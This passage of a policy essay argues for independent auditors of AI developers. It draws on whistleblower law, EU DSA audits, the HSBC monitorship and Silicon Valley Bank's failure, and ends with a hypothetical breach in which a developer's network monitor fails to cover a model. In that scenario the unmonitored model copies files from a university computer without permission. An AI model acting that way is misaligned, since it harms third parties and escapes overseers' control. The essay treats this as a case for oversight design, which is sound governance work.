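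- Employees may tell Cedar anything about tests, incidents and release decisions.
- They may show Cedar training methods on Alder's premises but may not send them.
- They may not share passwords or model weights.
- If they are unsure, they can ask a named official, who must answer in writing within one working day.

Alder could not punish anyone for following that official's answer. Under rules like these, an argument like Korbak's with OpenAI would depend mostly on a document both sides could read. The rules would also protect Alder, since an employee who sent out model weights could not claim to have misunderstood them.

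Finally, she needs protection from reprisal. A complete ban on dismissing people who talk to auditors would go too far, because a bad employee could avoid dismissal by booking an interview. Alder should be able to suspend anyone's access at once if it suspects a leak. But before it dismisses someone who has dealt with Cedar in the past year, an outside official could read the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether that contact was part of the reason. OpenAI could have used such a review to reassure its staff without publishing anything sensitive.

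### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company.

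A private auditor such as METR isn't on that list of recipients. The law probably wouldn't cover Korbak's work with METR anyway, because by his account he was doing his job as its contact, not reporting a danger or a crime. Whistleblower laws protect people who make accusations, but an auditor mostly needs answers to routine questions, such as which runs are missing from a dataset. A law that requires audits could fill this gap by protecting employees who answer the auditor truthfully, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing.

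The EU's whistleblower directive is more promising, because it lets a company appoint an outside body, such as an auditor, to run its internal reporting channel. If an AI developer appointed its auditor, the directive would protect staff who reported breaches of the law through that channel. It covers only reports of breaches, so it would not protect an engineer who was explaining a spreadsheet to the auditor.

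### What the companies publish

Companies can promise more protection than the law requires, but outsiders often can't see what they have promised. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy. None had published results, such as how many reports it received or how many whistleblowers later left. Some may have published more since.

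OpenAI released its policy after an outcry over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. AIWI rates only openness, not whether a policy is good or followed, so an engineer can learn little from OpenAI's first place about what would happen to her if she raised a concern.

Some employees fear reprisals that no policy on dismissal would prevent. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. People who distrust their employer are probably more likely to answer such a survey, but the fear is reasonable, since a manager can leave someone off a good project without giving a reason.

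An auditor who stays for several years could look for this. Cedar could keep a confidential list of the employees it interviewed and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs. Nine interviews would be too few to prove anything, but 200 might show a pattern. If interviewed staff left twice as often as their colleagues, Cedar would have a reason to ask Alder why.

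## What follows when an auditor finds a breach

If Cedar finds that Alder has broken a promise, somebody still has to make Alder put things right. The table lists seven possible consequences, from mildest to most forceful.

| Consequence | Who should hold the power | How the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice to managers | The auditor | Explain why the auditor is mistaken |
| Report to an independent board committee | The auditor sends it; the committee can give managers orders | Managers answer in writing but can't edit the report |
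| Report to a regulator | The auditor, under a legal duty | Send the regulator its own account |
| Publication | The auditor or the regulator | Correct errors of fact; ask an outside reviewer to remove secrets |
| Deadline for repair | The regulator | Propose another repair or a later date, with evidence |
| Penalty fixed in advance | A legislature or contract sets the amount; a regulator or court imposes it | Appeal to a court |
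| Suspension of a release | An official with legal authority | Get a hearing within days, while the suspension stands |

Private advice suits honest mistakes. If an engineer forgot to add a server to a list, her manager can fix it the same afternoon, and other engineers stay willing to talk to Cedar. Wills adds that companies have more reason to be open if they know it can earn them lighter oversight. But a manager may have ordered the breach, so Cedar should record its advice and go to the board committee if the manager doesn't act within a few days.

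A committee can overrule managers only if it knows what they are doing. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI's board got its information from a safety group whose members the chief executive appointed. Caputo wanted the board to approve those appointments and the group to have its own funds and protection from dismissal. An auditor who reports directly to the committee gives it another source of information. The White House accord goes no further than this, so if the committee decides to do nothing, that decision is final.

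The order is only approximate. A company about to sell shares may fear publication more than a fine, and a regulator who learns of an immediate danger should go straight to suspension. Suppose holding a release for two weeks costs Alder $15 million, and the breach creates a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the official should hold the release, even though an accident is unlikely and Alder will complain that the official overreacted.

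Alder may say that Cedar has its facts wrong, that the promise doesn't mean what Cedar thinks, or that the penalty is too heavy. Cedar can correct factual errors itself. A reviewer whom neither side chose should decide what the promise means, and a court should hear appeals against penalties. Cedar should print Alder's reply beside the finding so that readers can judge any unresolved disagreement.

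### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union already requires some technology companies to respond to their auditors. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that, under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo and pay for an independent audit. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that these audits must happen at least once a year.

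The audits also cover voluntary codes that a platform has joined. The form at the front of X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) has a question about both legal "obligations" and "commitments". One of these codes, the code on disinformation, began as a purely voluntary pledge. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes the first full round of reports from signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, since the EU recognised the code under the Act.

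A similar law could require auditors to check any safety pledge that an AI company had signed, without forcing the company to sign it. But a platform can leave a code, as Twitter (now X) left the disinformation code in 2023, and breaching a code doesn't automatically breach the Act.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who can't reach one issues a disclaimer. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt a report in which it explains how it will carry them out or why it won't. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Act, but it has to establish the breach itself.

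The first round of audits, published at the end of 2024, covered nineteen platforms and search engines. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, compared that round with the second, published a year later. Positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent of the total, conclusions with comments fell from 17 to 15 per cent, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent.

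Some of that improvement may not be real. The three shares add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they seem to leave out disclaimers. If auditors reached 100 conclusions in the first year, 11 of them negative, and in the second year replaced five of the negative ones with disclaimers, the negative share would fall to about 6 per cent without any platform changing what it did. The positive share would rise only to 76 per cent, though, so platforms probably did improve somewhat. According to KPMG, platforms had trouble with the same subjects in both years, including their terms and conditions and how they handle reports of illegal content.

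The Act's broadest duty is to assess and reduce the risks that a platform poses to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on this duty. FTI found, for example, that X had never examined whether showing borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, might create risks. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce the assessment.

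X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on this duty, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group, whose stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

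The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, after its own two-year investigation. It had not yet ruled on the duties where FTI had criticised X's compliance.

AI auditors could easily adopt the same habit. Several American authorities are investigating OpenAI, so an auditor who stayed silent about anything under investigation could say little about OpenAI's testing. A law could require the auditor to reach a conclusion from the available evidence and state that officials might know more. It could also require any new auditor to report on each of the previous auditor's unresolved findings, so companies would gain less by switching auditors.

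### The monitor at HSBC

American prosecutors sometimes agree not to put a company on trial if it pays a penalty, reforms itself and accepts an outside monitor. HSBC made such an agreement in December 2012, after it had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and had broken US sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion.

The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with HSBC ran for five years. The bank proposed three candidates for monitor, and the department, which could reject them all, chose Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor. HSBC had to give him access to any records, premises and employees he reasonably requested, and he reported every year to the bank, the department, the Federal Reserve and the British regulator.

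Cherkasky could not punish HSBC or order it to do anything. BuzzFeed News reports that the bank told his team they couldn't "dig around" in Swiss customers' accounts, and that in Sri Lanka the team had to promise not to look at politicians' accounts. These details come from unnamed sources, but American law ended at the border, and much of HSBC's business was abroad.

The monitor got some results. In his January 2015 report, Cherkasky found that senior managers had pressed the bank's internal auditors into making one report more favourable. HSBC moved to reassign those responsible and cut their bonuses. It also increased its staff working on financial crime from a few hundred in 2012 to about 5,000 in 2017. During the same years, according to ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, HSBC's Hong Kong branch kept moving money for a pyramid scheme that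 the bank's own staff had reported as suspicious. HSBC says it is a much safer institution than it was in 2012.

In March 2017 the Justice Department told the court that HSBC's problems were "systemic". Two people told BuzzFeed News that the team led by Cherkasky, the bank's monitor, later sent the department a long letter listing the bank's failures. In December the department announced that HSBC had met its obligations, and the monitor left. Two months later HSBC told its shareholders that the monitor thought the bank was "not yet adequately managing financial crime risk" in certain areas.

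The agreement may partly explain this. The department could extend it by up to a year if HSBC knowingly broke a term, but slow progress isn't a knowing breach. The department therefore had to choose between prosecuting a huge bank and leaving it unpunished. BuzzFeed News reports that bank staff used to joke about what might happen to Buffalo, a city where HSBC employed thousands, if the authorities were too harsh. A smaller penalty, such as a fixed sum for each missed deadline, would have been easier to impose.

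HSBC also paid for the monitor, whose team visited many of the more than 60 countries and territories where the bank operated. A monitor who charges by the hour has a reason to keep finding work, and companies have long complained about the expense. Since May 2025 the department has capped monitors' hourly rates and tried to keep total costs proportionate to the offence, according to the law firm Benesch. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that prosecutors now impose monitors only when "necessary", and that some monitorships ended early. Controlling the cost is sensible, but an AI company under a monitor could reasonably hope that the next administration would end the monitorship early.

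### The fight over publishing the report

The public has never seen Cherkasky's 2015 report, which is more than a thousand pages long. In January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered its release with the sensitive parts removed. An appeals court overturned the order in July 2017. It held that the judge could not supervise the agreement unless somebody had acted improperly, and that the report was therefore not a court document the public had a right to see (Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur, 2017, *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*).

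The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed then requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the department didn't answer in time. They lost in 2022 but won a second hearing on appeal. Judge Rogers wrote in *Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, Inc. v. United States Department of Justice* (2024) that the department had to show how releasing each part of the report would do harm.

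In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the redacted report himself and, on 15 January 2026, let the Justice Department withhold all of it. He agreed that criminals might learn from some passages, but thought further redactions would solve that problem. He ruled for the department because releasing the report would damage monitors' relations with foreign regulators, who had shared information on a promise of confidentiality. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed again. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*, from the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports the department.

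The monitor's terms included a promise of confidentiality from the start, and a court was still enforcing it eleven years after the report. An AI auditor's terms should therefore require a public version of its report from the start, so that everyone who talks to the auditor knows what may be published. Elise Bean, who led the Senate's investigation of HSBC, supported the monitor at first but changed her mind. She told BuzzFeed News, "Secret oversight and secret reports don't produce meaningful change."

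The oversight was only partly secret, because Gleeson had also ordered the department to file public summaries every quarter. Outsiders learned from these summaries about the managers who pressed the internal auditors, and there is no sign that the disclosure ruined the monitor's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI, in which the board and in some cases regulators get the full report, and everyone else gets a summary or redacted version.

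### Silicon Valley Bank

Officials with far more power than Cherkasky can also fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, after interest rates rose, its bonds lost value and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. beSpacific reports an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the national deposit insurance fund.

Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision. Similar banks had about a third as many, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The oldest finding dated from June 2019. Six concerned whether the bank could pay depositors who wanted their money back, and supervisors had told the bank about those six in November 2021, 16 months before it failed.

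| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Reported six weaknesses in how the bank planned for withdrawals; considered lowering its governance rating but decided they lacked support for it |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the ratings, then began planning an informal enforcement action, an agreement requiring repairs |
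| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that customers had withdrawn $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the agreement when the bank failed |

Several things slowed them down. Staff told the reviewers that, after a policy change, they felt they had to gather more evidence before acting and to reduce the burden on banks. The team that took over in 2021, when the bank became large enough for stricter supervision, was reluctant to overturn a "satisfactory" rating that the previous team had just given. Several offices had to approve the agreement, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would produce more to include.

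Better enforcement might not have saved the bank. About a dozen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems and data security, which had little to do with the collapse. Only one dealt directly with interest rates, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the known ones quickly enough. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors of large banks look at future risks and financial indicators together.

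The lower rating in August 2022 created a presumption that supervisors would act, but it didn't set a deadline. If the rules had given them 60 days, they would have had to issue the agreement in October or explain in writing why not. Rules for AI should set deadlines for the regulator as well as the company, because officials can easily justify waiting for more evidence.

### Insurers, customers and investors

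After a bad audit, insurers can raise the price of cover or refuse it, customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can sell, all without waiting for officials to act. Brundage and colleagues want governments to encourage this market pressure by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Governments should also, they argue, require the frontier developers that supply them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

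Higher insurance premiums may be a small penalty. If Alder pays $4 million a year for insurance and a bad report doubles the price, it loses $4 million, compared with the $130 million it gains by skipping its tests. Losing all cover would hurt much more if hospitals and government departments refused to buy from an uninsured developer. But a department that has built its systems around Alder's model may find it easier to grant an exception than to switch to Birch.

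Investors may tolerate a breach whose harm falls on other people. They may also hear the most important findings late. HSBC's shareholders could read some of the monitor's criticisms in public summaries during his term, but they learned of his final conclusions only after it ended. None of these groups can order Alder to repair anything. If an insurer stops covering Alder, it deals with its own risk but leaves Alder's monitor broken.

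### Whether a clean audit gives false comfort

A favourable report may do harm if people trust a company more than the evidence justifies. PwC, for example, approved Facebook's privacy controls before the company's $5 billion penalty in 2019. Bank supervisors also rated Silicon Valley Bank's ability to meet withdrawals as "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. Those ratings were confidential, so they can't have misled depositors, but they may well have reassured the bank's directors.

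A clean audit report is more reassuring when the auditor misses fewer breaches. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers are hiding a serious breach, and an auditor finds 60 per cent of such breaches and never reports one that isn't there. The auditor catches 12 of the 20 and gives clean reports to the other 88 developers, eight of which have a breach. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a breach from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the auditor found 95 per cent of breaches, a clean report would lower it to about 1 per cent.

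Both reports might read "no breach found". If a hospital treats the first as proof of safety and lets the model change prescriptions, the audit may have increased the danger to patients.

The usual reply is that an opinion must state its scope and the auditor's confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report follow a standard structure that includes both. Cedar might write that from January to March it attempted 300 forbidden connections from Alder's released models, that the monitor blocked them all, and that Cedar is therefore 95 per cent confident the monitor misses fewer than one in a hundred. It would add that it did not examine how Alder protects its model weights, so that readers concerned about theft would know the report does not cover it.

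Most people won't read that far, and Alder's advertisements will say "independently audited". Regulators could require Alder to state the audit's scope and level of assurance whenever it mentions the audit, as they already require lenders to state an interest rate in a standard form. Some false comfort would remain, but it has to be weighed against the comfort people take from a company's unaudited claims, which often have less evidence to support them.

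### One breach from discovery to remedy

Suppose a law requires Alder to keep the promises in its safety framework and gives a regulator the powers in the first table. Alder has promised that its network monitor will cover every model within 24 hours after the model arrives on new servers. The penalty is $1 million for each day of a breach, or half that if Alder reports the breach itself.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Whose duty it is |
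|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Alder moves an unreleased model to three groups of new servers | Alder must extend the monitor by 4 April |
| 11 April | Cedar compares the list of running models with the monitor's coverage and finds a gap | Cedar must tell the responsible manager that day |
| 12 April | The manager says the repair can wait until June, because the monitor slows the work | Cedar must report to the board committee and the regulator at the same time |
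| 14 April | The regulator sets a deadline of 28 April | The regulator must respond within two days |
| 19 April | Alder objects that the promise covers only released models, and that the monitor covered one group of servers all along | Alder must object within five days |
| 24 April | An outside reviewer rejects the first objection and accepts the second | Cedar must correct its report |
| 29 April | One group of servers is still outside the monitor, so the regulator suspends the release planned for 4 May | The regulator must act the day after a missed deadline |
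| 6 May | Alder finishes the repair | Cedar must test it and search the servers' records for April |
| 11 May | The regulator lifts the suspension | Alder may release the model, a week late |
| 1 June | Cedar publishes the finding, the correction and Alder's reply | Cedar must state what it examined and how confident it is |

Cedar finds in the servers' records that the model copied files from a university's computer without permission. Alder has to tell the university within a day, because repairing the monitor doesn't help anyone the model has already harmed. Cedar publishes its report after the repair so that attackers can't use it to find a gap that is still open.

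The breach lasts 32 days, from 4 April to 5 May, so Alder owes $32 million. If running without the monitor saved it $400,000 a day, it gained $12.8 million. Even with a 71 per cent chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is about $23 million, which is more than Alder gained. A fine of $1 million, the most California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would have left Alder with a profit of nearly $12 million.

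The penalty runs from the first day of the breach, not from the repair deadline. Otherwise Alder could leave the monitor off until somebody noticed, repair it on time and keep the savings. If Alder had reported the breach itself, it would still have owed $500,000 a day, slightly more than it was saving, so it couldn't have profited by reporting late.

The regulator might hesitate, as the Federal Reserve did. The law could therefore require Cedar to make an announcement on 30 April if the regulator had neither acted nor given a reason for not acting. Cedar would have to say that it had reported a breach on 12 April and that the breach was continuing, but it wouldn't have to say which servers were exposed.
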